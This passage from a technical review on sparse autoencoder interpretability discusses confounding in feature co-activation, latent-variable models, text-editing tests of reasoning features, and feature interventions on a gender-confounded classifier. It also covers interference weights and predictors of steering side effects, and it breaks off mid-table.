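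A weaker version of the problem occurs in psychology, where researchers often fit Ising models only to people who have at least some minimum number of symptoms. Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score*, explain that this selection weakens positive couplings and can turn weak or absent ones negative. Their correction for pseudo-likelihood drops the cases in which the minimum and a person's other symptoms together determine whether a given symptom is present. In a TopK SAE, the other features always determine whether a given feature is active, so the same correction would discard all the data.

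Couplings between rare features are hard to estimate in any SAE. A dictionary with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible couplings, and two independent features that each fire on one token in 10,000 fire together about once in 100 million tokens. A penalty strong enough to suppress chance couplings among so many pairs will also suppress some real ones, so a missing coupling may mean only that the corpus contained too few examples.

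### Modeling contexts that no feature marks

Statisticians have a remedy for common causes that nobody measured. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky introduced it for normally distributed data in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010). Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Fused Latent and Graphical Model for Multivariate Binary Data*, combined it with the Ising model. With $x_i = 1$ for firing and 0 for silence, their model gives a pattern the probability

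$$p(x) \propto \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}(S+L)\,x\big)$$

The matrix $S$ contains the direct links, and $L$ contains the links that come from hidden variables. If a hidden variable affects feature $i$ with strength $a_i$, it adds $a_i a_j$ to the link between $i$ and $j$. For example, a context that affects three features with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5 adds 2 to the link between the first and second, 1 to the link between the first and third, and 0.5 to the link between the second and third. A single column of strengths determines all these links, so one hidden variable gives $L$ a rank of one, and several give it a low rank. The fitting procedure penalizes both the links in $S$ and the rank of $L$, and does not require the number of hidden variables in advance.

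Chen, Li and colleagues tried this on a personality questionnaire with 79 yes-or-no items and 824 respondents. The method found three hidden factors, corresponding to the three traits the questionnaire was designed to measure, and 346 direct links between items, about 11% of all pairs. Several of the strongest links joined items with nearly the same meaning, such as one about stopping to think before acting and one about looking before you leap. In an SAE, the hidden factors might correspond to contexts and the remaining links to features with overlapping meanings.

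Their simulations suggest caution about individual links. The simplest had 30 items, one hidden factor and 15 real links. With 4,000 observations, the method found all the real links but also reported about 12 false ones, or 2.8% of the 420 unlinked pairs. In the other two settings, false links had almost disappeared at that sample size.

The data determine only the sum $S + L$, so separating the two parts requires assumptions. Nussbaum and Giesen (2019), in *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables*, prove that the two parts can be separated with enough data if, among other conditions, the hidden influence is spread over many variables and each variable has few direct links. A code context affects thousands of features, so most of its influence should go into $L$. The links among five features that cover a range of years should remain in $S$ because they are concentrated in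 one small group.

But a template that affects only five features would also remain in $S$, while a quantity spread across hundreds of redundant features might end up in $L$. The method therefore separates links largely by how many features they involve, which only roughly indicates their cause. It handles mutual exclusion better. If $n$ features all have negative links with one another, $L$ would need at least $n-1$ hidden variables to reproduce the pattern, so the penalty on rank should leave most tiled groups in $S$.

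Applying this to a full dictionary would require many samples. In Nussbaum and Giesen's theorem, the number required for $d$ variables grows at least as fast as $d \log d$, which is about 340,000 for 32,768 features, before a constant factor that could be large. Tokens from the same document are also not independent samples. *Latent variable model selection for Gaussian conditional random fields* (Frot, Jostins and McVean, 2015) fitted a related model for normally distributed data to thousands of variables, while also conditioning on measured genetic variables. A version for SAE features could condition on the Pile's source labels in the same way. This would account for the known sources even if no feature represented them, and leave the hidden variables to capture finer contexts.

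## Reasoning text: inserting cues and paraphrasing

Statistical controls can only use the texts already in a corpus. If the word "wait" appears mostly where someone corrects a mistake, few texts contain one without the other, so it is hard to tell whether a feature responds to the word or to the correction. Researchers can create more of these cases by adding "wait" where nothing is corrected or by rewording a correction to leave it out.

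Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made such edits in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test features that fire more strongly on chains of thought than on ordinary text. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. Earlier work had interpreted features like these as representing reasoning. The study tested features one at a time, but its method can be extended to pairs.

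### Selecting candidates by contrast

The reasoning texts came from two collections of chains of thought, one for 1,000 difficult math problems (s1K-1.1) and one for about 6,000 questions on many subjects (General Inquiry). The ordinary texts came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of their typical spread:

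$$d = \frac{\bar a_{reasoning} - \bar a_{ordinary}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over the two sets of texts. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning texts and 4 on ordinary ones, and $s$ is 2.5, then $d$ is 0.8. If both distributions are bell-shaped with equal spread, a random reasoning text will activate the feature more strongly than a random ordinary text 71% of the time.

The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. Ma and colleagues repeated the procedure in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine the two reasoning collections with several layers of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The other eight use three more models or a different ranking score.

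This contrast picks up much more than reasoning. The math texts differ from the Pile in subject and style, and language models wrote their chains of thought. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens also left mostly their openings, which tend to introduce the steps that follow. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly in both, so most candidates probably reflect something narrower.

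### Inserting a feature's strongest tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, token pairs and token triples that most activated it in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into ordinary texts in eight ways, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing random words. They then calculated Cohen's $d$ between 500 edited and 500 unedited texts and kept the largest of the eight values. The table shows their results summed over the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations.

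| Class | Effect of insertion | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p$ < 0.05 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or $p$ of at least 0.05 | 364 (26%) |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each main configuration responded at least weakly, as did 43% to 96% in each of the other eight. With a response as weak as a $d$ of 0.2, an edited text activates the feature more strongly than an unedited one only 56% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, about half of the candidates responded, but only 1% or 2% were fully token-driven.

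Taking the strongest of eight methods raises the count, because a feature needs to respond to only one of them. Chance adds little to the count, though, because with 500 texts on each side the sampling error of $d$ is about 0.06, and an unresponsive feature would reach 0.2 with at least one method less than 1% of the time.

A bigger weakness is that the edited texts are compared with unedited ones, because inserting any three tokens disrupts a text. In the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues compared the methods, placing tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of features. The start of a text is an unusual position, and Clarke and colleagues excluded the marker found there because it made so many features fire. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens.

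In the same configuration, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 seen on reasoning text. But a few features with very large activations dominate these averages. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so for a typical feature the inserted tokens produced about a third of the difference.

### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples for 248 of the 364 context-dependent features. Gemini received the tokens and texts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, it wrote five ordinary texts containing the pattern and five paraphrases meant to keep the meaning of the reasoning texts but change their wording.

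An ordinary text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. One Gemma 3 4B feature fired on the "I" in "First, I need to". It also fired on a text about wiping crumbs off a table, but not on a paraphrase that still contained the reasoning for dividing nine cookies among three friends.

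A feature counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fired reliably on reasoning, stayed inactive on ordinary text containing the same phrases, and remained stable under paraphrase. None of the 248 features met these criteria, nor did any of the 126 examined in the other configurations.

These criteria are strict, because a few failures among as many as 50 paraphrases can count against a feature. A feature that fired on 90% of paraphrases, independently each time, would have an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50. But in a tally of 153 features, 75% needed no more than two rounds, or ten paraphrases, and a feature with a 10% failure rate would fail at least three times in ten only 7% of the time. Most of the features were therefore probably far more sensitive to wording than that, at least when the paraphrases were written to stop them from firing.

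The quality of the counterexamples is harder to judge because Gemini both wrote them and made the final classifications. Some of the published "non-reasoning" texts arguably contain reasoning. In one, the narrator works out which car tire is low and what pressure it needs. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to preserve. In one original, the writer plans how to answer a question about AI ethics, but the paraphrase only states where the risks lie. The cookie paraphrase is much better because it keeps the division. Independent raters who did not know the activations could check how many of the counterexamples are valid.

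A paraphrase can also turn off a feature without removing anything the feature detects. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this problem in TopK SAEs, which keep only the most active features on each token, so a feature can drop out when others become more active. When they raised the number of features kept on each token from 32 to 128 in GPT-2, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50%. In one of their SAEs, features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues paraphrased the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Those activations were probably far above any cutoff, so this effect is unlikely to explain many of their results.

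### A theorem about stable cues

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why an SAE might represent cues better than reasoning. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that always appears with the same strength $a$. The vector $g$ varies at random over $k-1$ other directions, which stand for the many ways to phrase and organize the same kind of reasoning. The average squared length of $b\,g$ is $b^2$, however many directions share it. A sparse code $z$ then minimizes

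$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions, all perpendicular to one another. The best code moves every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that were smaller than this. The cue loses only $\lambda/2$ of its strength. But the coordinates of the varying part have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so when there are many of them, nearly all are too small to survive. The theorem limits how much of the varying part remains:

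$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The code keeps 0.9 of the cue's strength, or 81% of its squared length. If the reasoning varies over 400 directions, the code keeps at most 5.4% of the reasoning part's average squared length. With 900 directions, it keeps at most 0.3%.

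The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the cue has one steady direction while the reasoning is spread evenly over many. If backtracking also had a steady direction, the same calculation would show that it is preserved just as well as the cue. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains the right directions, and does not model how an SAE learns them. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. It describes one way SAEs could miss reasoning, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

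### What the edits can distinguish

If inserting a cue activates a feature, the cue is sufficient to activate it, but the feature may also respond to something else. The table shows four simplified kinds of feature.

| The feature responds to | Cue inserted into ordinary text | Cue removed from reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| The cue alone | Fires | Silent |
| Either the cue or the reasoning | Fires | Fires |
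| The cue only when reasoning is present | Silent | Silent |
| The reasoning alone | Silent | Fires |

Ma and colleagues tested paraphrases only on features that had not responded to inserted tokens. Their results therefore cannot separate features that respond only to a cue from features that respond to either the cue or the reasoning. Some of the 1,036 candidates that responded to inserted tokens could respond to either. A feature that fires on "wait" only during a correction carries information about reasoning, but it would also fail the criteria because it would not fire on a paraphrase without "wait". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that features may mix cues with aspects of reasoning.

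They also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), a classifier given all the features together predicted whether a reasoning step was correct and whether it was logical, with accuracy at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer. The classifier might have relied partly on wording. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) attributes reasoning to coordinated interactions among features, and found that suppressing the most active features of a reasoning model also disrupted the formatting of its mathematics. But the most active features may have many functions, so the disruption is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

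A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues is also inconclusive. They added three of the candidate features to the model's activity, one at a time, at twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 38% to 14%, 20% or 33%, depending on the feature. Such strong steering may simply have damaged the model's output.

### Features of longer passages

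Single tokens may be too small a unit for finding reasoning, since a change of plan usually takes more than one word. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activation vectors averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They compared these with two token-level SAEs, an ordinary one and a "Temporal" one whose training encourages neighboring tokens to activate similar features. All the SAEs used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the same billion tokens from the Pile.

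The test covered five relations: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and generalizing from examples. A language model wrote 500 passages for each relation. Wang and colleagues used 400 of them to choose one feature per relation from each SAE. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of Pile documents exceeded it. For each of the remaining 100 passages, the language model wrote one version that kept the relation but avoided the cues, and another that kept cues but dropped the relation. For backtracking, the first could describe a traveler who finds a road blocked and turns back, without using the word "wait", and the second could be a request to wait at the entrance.

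The backtracking feature of the SAE trained to reconstruct chunk averages detected 66% of the cue-free passages, while the token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. For all five relations, Wang and colleagues averaged the share of cue-free passages detected with the share of cue-only passages correctly rejected. The ordinary token-level SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal one 25.9%. Both did worse at telling reasoning from cues than a feature that never fired, which would score 50%. The Temporal SAE's features fired on cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free passages.

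The test was harder on the token-level features than on the chunk-level ones, because it targeted words that activated the token-level features. The cue-free passages removed these words and the cue-only passages kept them, but the test did not do the same for wording that might activate the chunk-level features. The results are therefore good evidence that the token-level features depended on those words, but weaker evidence that the chunk-level features recognize reasoning regardless of wording. A more balanced comparison would also find and remove the strongest cues for each SAE.

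The results also depended on how token scores were combined. Wang and colleagues originally used the highest activation on any token in a document. When they averaged activations within 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, the ordinary token-level SAE's detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rate of correctly rejecting cue-only passages rose by 24 points. Some of the difference between token-level and chunk-level SAEs could therefore come from scoring rather than from what the features represent.

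These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, partly because the standards differ. The chunk-level backtracking feature missed 34 of 100 cue-free passages, so a search for three paraphrases that fail to activate it would probably succeed. The two groups also define reasoning differently. Wang and colleagues include planning, which they define as organizing actions toward a goal. By that definition, some of Ma and colleagues' false positives are reasoning, including a text about how hikers should cross a mountain pass.

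### A two-by-two design for feature pairs

Gemini described two features from the same layer of Gemma 3 4B as detectors of the phrase "First, I need to", both active on the word "I". If they fire together in chains of thought, a co-activation map might place them in a "reasoning" group when only the phrase connects them. A researcher could test this by writing four versions of each text, with the context and the cue each either kept or changed:

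| | Cue kept | Cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Context kept** | First, I need to share nine cookies among three friends. | Start by sharing nine cookies among three friends. |
| **Context changed** | First, I need to wipe the table. | Start by wiping the table. |

In a natural corpus, a phrase and its usual context tend to appear together, so stratifying by token may leave too few texts in which they are separate. Editing provides equal numbers of all four versions. The researcher then records both features on every version and compares the results with these predictions:

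| Source of the correlation | Both kept | Only cue changed | Only context changed | Both changed | Association within each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context | Both fire | Both fire | Neither fires | Neither fires | None |
| Shared cue | Both fire | Neither fires | Both fire | Neither fires | None |
| A tie independent of both | Both or neither, depending on the text | Both or neither | Both or neither | Both or neither | Positive |

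Real features will follow these patterns only approximately, so the researcher should compare firing rates and calculate phi within each version. Pooling the versions could create a correlation, just as mixing code and prose did in the constructed corpus.

The version that changes both the context and the cue is easy to overlook but important. If either the cue or the context is enough to activate both features, changing only one leaves both features active, so the link between them appears independent of both factors. The features become inactive only when both factors change. If the features instead need the cue and the context together, changing either one deactivates them, and a researcher who tried only one kind of edit would attribute the correlation entirely to the factor they changed.

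An association that remains within the versions could come from a property of the texts that the edits didn't change, such as their subject or level of formality. It could also come from joint encoding or, for features in different layers, from a direct relation between them. Testing for a direct relation requires interventions inside the model.

Comparing how the two features change within each text removes some of these remaining differences. Suppose both features fire on 100 original texts, and changing the phrase stops each feature from firing on 50 of them. If the edit affects the features independently, both should stop firing on about 25 texts. A much larger overlap would suggest that the features depend on the same thing. It could also mean that the editor changed some texts more thoroughly than others, so the researcher needs to measure how much each edit changed.

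### Edits that change more than intended

Language models make it practical to edit many texts, but they often change properties other than the intended one. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with reward models, which score the responses of other language models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then told a language model to change only whether each review began with a vowel. The model also corrected the typos.

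One of these reviews originally scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect. Over the whole set of reviews, double rewriting gave an estimate near zero however many typos they had added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became more biased as the number of typos increased.

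The same precaution would help with feature pairs. The researcher can have the language model rewrite all four versions, including the one that keeps both context and cue, so that corrected typos or smoother prose affect them all. Reber and colleagues proved that double rewriting gives unbiased estimates if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and simply add to the score. The first condition would fail if removing a phrase shortens a text while inserting it lengthens one, as may happen.

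SAE features can easily violate the second condition because they have thresholds. Suppose a feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(c + t - 1)$, where $c$ is 1 if the cue is present and $t$ is 1 if the text is free of typos. The cue has no effect in texts with typos, but it raises the activation from 0 to 1 in corrected texts. If the original texts all had typos, double rewriting would give an estimated effect of 1, although the true effect in those texts is 0.

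The rewrites by Wang and colleagues were new passages, so they changed far more than the cue or the relation. The cue-free passages had different people, and the cue-only passages kept the people and setting but described different events. Averaging over 100 passages reduces the effect of accidental differences, but not of systematic ones, such as a tendency to write the cue-free passages more like stories.

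For pairs of features, even a side effect that varies from text to text can create a correlation. If the language model makes some texts more formal than others, two features for formal prose may fire together within each of the four versions and appear to be associated independently of context and cue. Comparing their association in the rewritten texts with that in the originals would help detect this. The design is impossible for some pairs because the cue is part of the context. For example, replacing the keyword "def" in Python code would break it.

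## Gender and profession: intervening on features and measuring their connections

Researchers can intervene inside a model to test links between features that they cannot test by editing texts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) intervened on features to repair a classifier trained on confounded data, then tested it on data without the confounding.

### A classifier trained on confounded biographies

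Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They ran each biography through a language model, either Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-70M, and gave the classifier the average of the model's activations over the biography.

They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier and kept the most influential ones, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, they judged 55 and 43 of these irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of the features they removed fired on words related to women and promoted "husband" and "née", while one they kept fired on "nurse" and "RN". In another version, they retrained the classifier on the same confounded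 biographies with the removed features still at zero.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched each person's profession, the percentage that matched gender ("nurse" for a woman, "professor" for a man), and the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time.

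| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Rejected features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Rejected features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
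| Features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, the repaired classifiers performed almost as well as those trained on balanced data, even though the features were chosen without balanced labels. Removing the most harmful neurons worked much less well, even when balanced labels were used to choose them, because the neurons that carried information about gender also helped identify the profession.

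The random features are a weak baseline because most features in a large dictionary probably don't fire on a given biography. Also, only 12 features remained in the Pythia circuit and 3 in the Gemma circuit after the human judgments. Removing every feature in the circuit and retraining would show how much those judgments contributed.

### What balanced data can reveal

In the training data, a classifier that goes by gender gives the same answers as one that goes by profession, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. Half of the balanced test set has the familiar combinations, and there a prediction matches both profession and gender or neither. The other half consists of female professors and male nurses, and there a prediction matches exactly one of the two. If $p$ and $g$ are the shares of all predictions that match profession and gender, and $c$ is the accuracy on the familiar half,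 then

$$p + g = c + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For the original Pythia classifier, $c$ is 0.619 + 0.874 − 0.5 = 0.993, or 99.3%. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar half is $2p - c$, or 24.5%. After the features are removed and the classifier is retrained, the two figures are 95.1% and 91.1%.

Balanced data can separate features in the same way. Suppose one feature fires on 90% of women's biographies and 10% of men's, and another fires on 80% of nurses' biographies and 5% of professors', with no other link between them. Their phi would be 0.61 in the training data and 0 in the balanced data. Stratifying the training data by gender would also bring phi to 0, but it would not show whether the second feature responds to nursing or to women, because all the women in the training data are nurses. The balanced data shows which, because it includes male nurses and female professors.

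Balancing removes only the correlation between the balanced properties. Nurses' biographies mention hospitals more often than professors' do, so a feature for nursing and a feature for hospitals would still fire together.

### Estimating the effect of a feature

Marks and colleagues measure a feature's importance by its indirect effect on some number $m$ computed from the model's output. For the prompt "The teacher", $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $a$ is the feature's normal activation and $a'$ its activation on "The teachers", the indirect effect is

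$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

The "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to $a'$ and runs the rest of the model on the original prompt. The biographies had no paired texts, so $a'$ was zero for them.

Running the model again for every feature would be slow. A cheaper estimate multiplies the change in activation by the slope of $m$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

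Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. It was accurate for most features but often too small in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between $a$ and $a'$ instead.

For a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$, they multiply three factors:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\times\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\times(u' - u)$$

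They calculate the middle factor with all the features between $u$ and $d$ held fixed, so it covers only $u$'s direct effect on $d$. The product of the factors measures how much of $u$'s effect on the output passes through $d$. It is zero if $d$ has no effect on the output, even if $u$ drives $d$ strongly. Someone who only wants to know whether $u$ drives $d$ should therefore leave out the first factor, or change $u$ and record $d$.

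### Co-activation without influence

A small example shows how this differs from both co-activation and balanced data. Let $u$ be an early feature with an activation of 2 on women's biographies and 0 on men's. A later feature $d$ could get its input from three sources:

- nursing words, with $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(3n - 1)$, where $n$ is 1 if the person is a nurse and 0 otherwise;
- women's first names, with $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(3w - 1)$, where $w$ is 1 if the person is a woman and 0 otherwise;
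- the early feature, with $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5u - 1)$.

| Input to the later feature | Correlation in the training data | Correlation in balanced data | Later feature on a female nurse, before and after setting $u$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing words | 1 | 0 | 2, then 2 |
| Women's first names | 1 | 1 | 2, then 2 |
| The early feature | 1 | 1 | 2, then 0 |

In all three cases, the two features are perfectly correlated in the training data. Balanced data rule out the first case, but only the intervention distinguishes the second from the third. When the input is names, the two features always fire together, but changing the earlier one doesn't change the later one.

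The third case also shows how the slope can give a wrong estimate. The slope of $d$ is 1.5 and $u$ falls by 2, so the simple estimate is a drop of 3, but $d$ drops by only 2 because it cannot go below zero. Averaging the slope over ten points gives an estimated drop of 1.8.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a similar pattern in a real model. They gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and identified one group of features for Michael Jordan and another for sports. Both groups were active, and suppressing either strongly affected the prediction "basketball". But suppressing one group affected the other comparatively little, so the two mostly contributed to the answer in parallel.

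They also compared their graphs with interventions on many pairs of features. An earlier feature's influence on a later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature changed when they removed the earlier one.

### Connection weights that ignore the data

An intervention gives an answer for one text at a time, whereas the product of two transcoder features' directions is the same for every text. Ameisen and colleagues calculated such products for a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can add to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The connection weight from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

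$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}\Big)\cdot w_t$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction that the source adds at layer $\ell$, $w_t$ is the target's encoder direction, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. As before, the source's direct contribution on a token is its activation times this weight. This leaves out effects that pass through attention or other features.

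Connections between features are hard to interpret because almost every pair has one, since a model has far more features than dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.03. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and with that many possible targets, a feature's largest dot product will be about 0.16 by chance alone. Some of these large weights join features that never fire on the same text, so they never affect what the model does. Interpretability researchers call them interference weights. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

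*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* suggests one reason why training might not remove such overlaps.

This 2026 paper analyzes a simplified SAE and predicts that training separates mainly the directions of features that often fire together. Features that rarely fire together can keep overlapping directions because the overlap seldom causes an error. The analysis covers features in a single dictionary, so it applies to connections between layers only by analogy.

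### Reweighting by co-activation

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each connection weight by a statistic of how the two features fire. With $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the activations of source and target, and averages over all tokens in a corpus, their two versions are

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

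Expected residual attribution (ERA) is a source feature's average direct contribution to a target feature, counting only tokens on which the target fires. The target-weighted version (TWERA) multiplies the weight between them by the source's average activation, giving more emphasis to tokens where the target fires strongly. If two features never fire together, both scores are zero. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense when sorted by TWERA.

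But the scores now depend on the corpus. In the invented corpus of code and prose, source A connects to target B with a weight of 0.5, and both have an activation of 1 whenever they fire. A second source, C, connects to B with a weight of 0.2 and fires on 60% of code blocks and 60% of prose blocks, independently of B.

| Share of code | TWERA from A to B | TWERA from C to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
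| 10% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The connection from A is the stronger of the two when code makes up half or a tenth of the corpus, but the weaker when code makes up a hundredth, even though the model's weights are the same in every row. ERA is even more sensitive to the proportion of code, and for A it falls by a factor of 40 between the first row and the last.

Reweighting can also give a high score to a connection with a tiny weight. A weight of 0.01 has a TWERA of 0.4 if the source's weighted average activation is 40, while a weight of 0.5 has a TWERA of only 0.1 if that average is 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with strong TWERA values. Two features that are active in the same context could therefore look closely connected even if the weight between them is tiny and accidental. *Circuit Insights* (2025) treats TWERA's dependence on the dataset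 as a limit on its reliability as a weight-based method.

The opposite error occurs when one feature inhibits another. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and places suppress features for being unable to answer. The better the suppression works, the less often the two fire together, and the closer TWERA gets to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping the raw weights and including only the 2,931 features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems with two numbers below 100. Most connections among these features were interpretable. The choice of features still depends on the data, although the weights no longer do, and the resulting map describes only addition.

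### Measuring what a connection does

Turner, Wu and Batson examined the problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), using a model small enough that they could measure the effects of individual connections. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs produces about 331 million weights.

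The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. This is clear evidence of interference because it involves only tokens and outputs, so it does not depend on how well a dictionary describes the model.

Turner and colleagues scored connections in two ways. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when someone removes the connection. Effectiveness estimates how much the removal changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

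$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ lists the connection's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. If a connection adds 2 to the score of a single token, its effectiveness on that text is 0.42 when the token has a probability of 30%, but only 0.0002 when the probability is 0.01%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

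Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 connections, 48% were helpful on average, so keeping only the helpful ones would still leave far too many for a person to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that a simpler map will require a better way of dividing the model into parts, not just better filtering.

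Effectiveness can reveal inhibition that TWERA would probably miss. One feature fires mainly on line breaks in code, and some of its most effective connections are negative ones from features for other kinds of whitespace. These connections keep the feature from firing strongly on those tokens, so the source and target features are seldom highly active together.

These scores also depend on the input distribution. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens of the training corpus, and the connection from "IN" to "utions" is useless only on similar text. Weights calculated without data include connections that never matter, but excluding those connections requires an assumption about which texts the model will process.

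### Predicting the side effects of steering

If co-activation reflected connections inside the model, it might help predict what else changes when someone steers a feature. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested several kinds of predictors on 300 features from each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activation vector at the last token of various texts, then measured stability (how consistently the steering changed the output across texts) and collateral change (the number of features in a later layer whose activation moved by more than 0.05).

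The co-activation predictors describe how many other features fired alongside the steered one and how evenly its joint firing was spread among them. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes on features held out when fitting the regression. The combined predictors add the feature's geometry, its firing pattern and its direct effect on output tokens, but not its activation strength.

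| Model | Stability: co-activation | Stability: combined | Collateral change: co-activation | Collateral change: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
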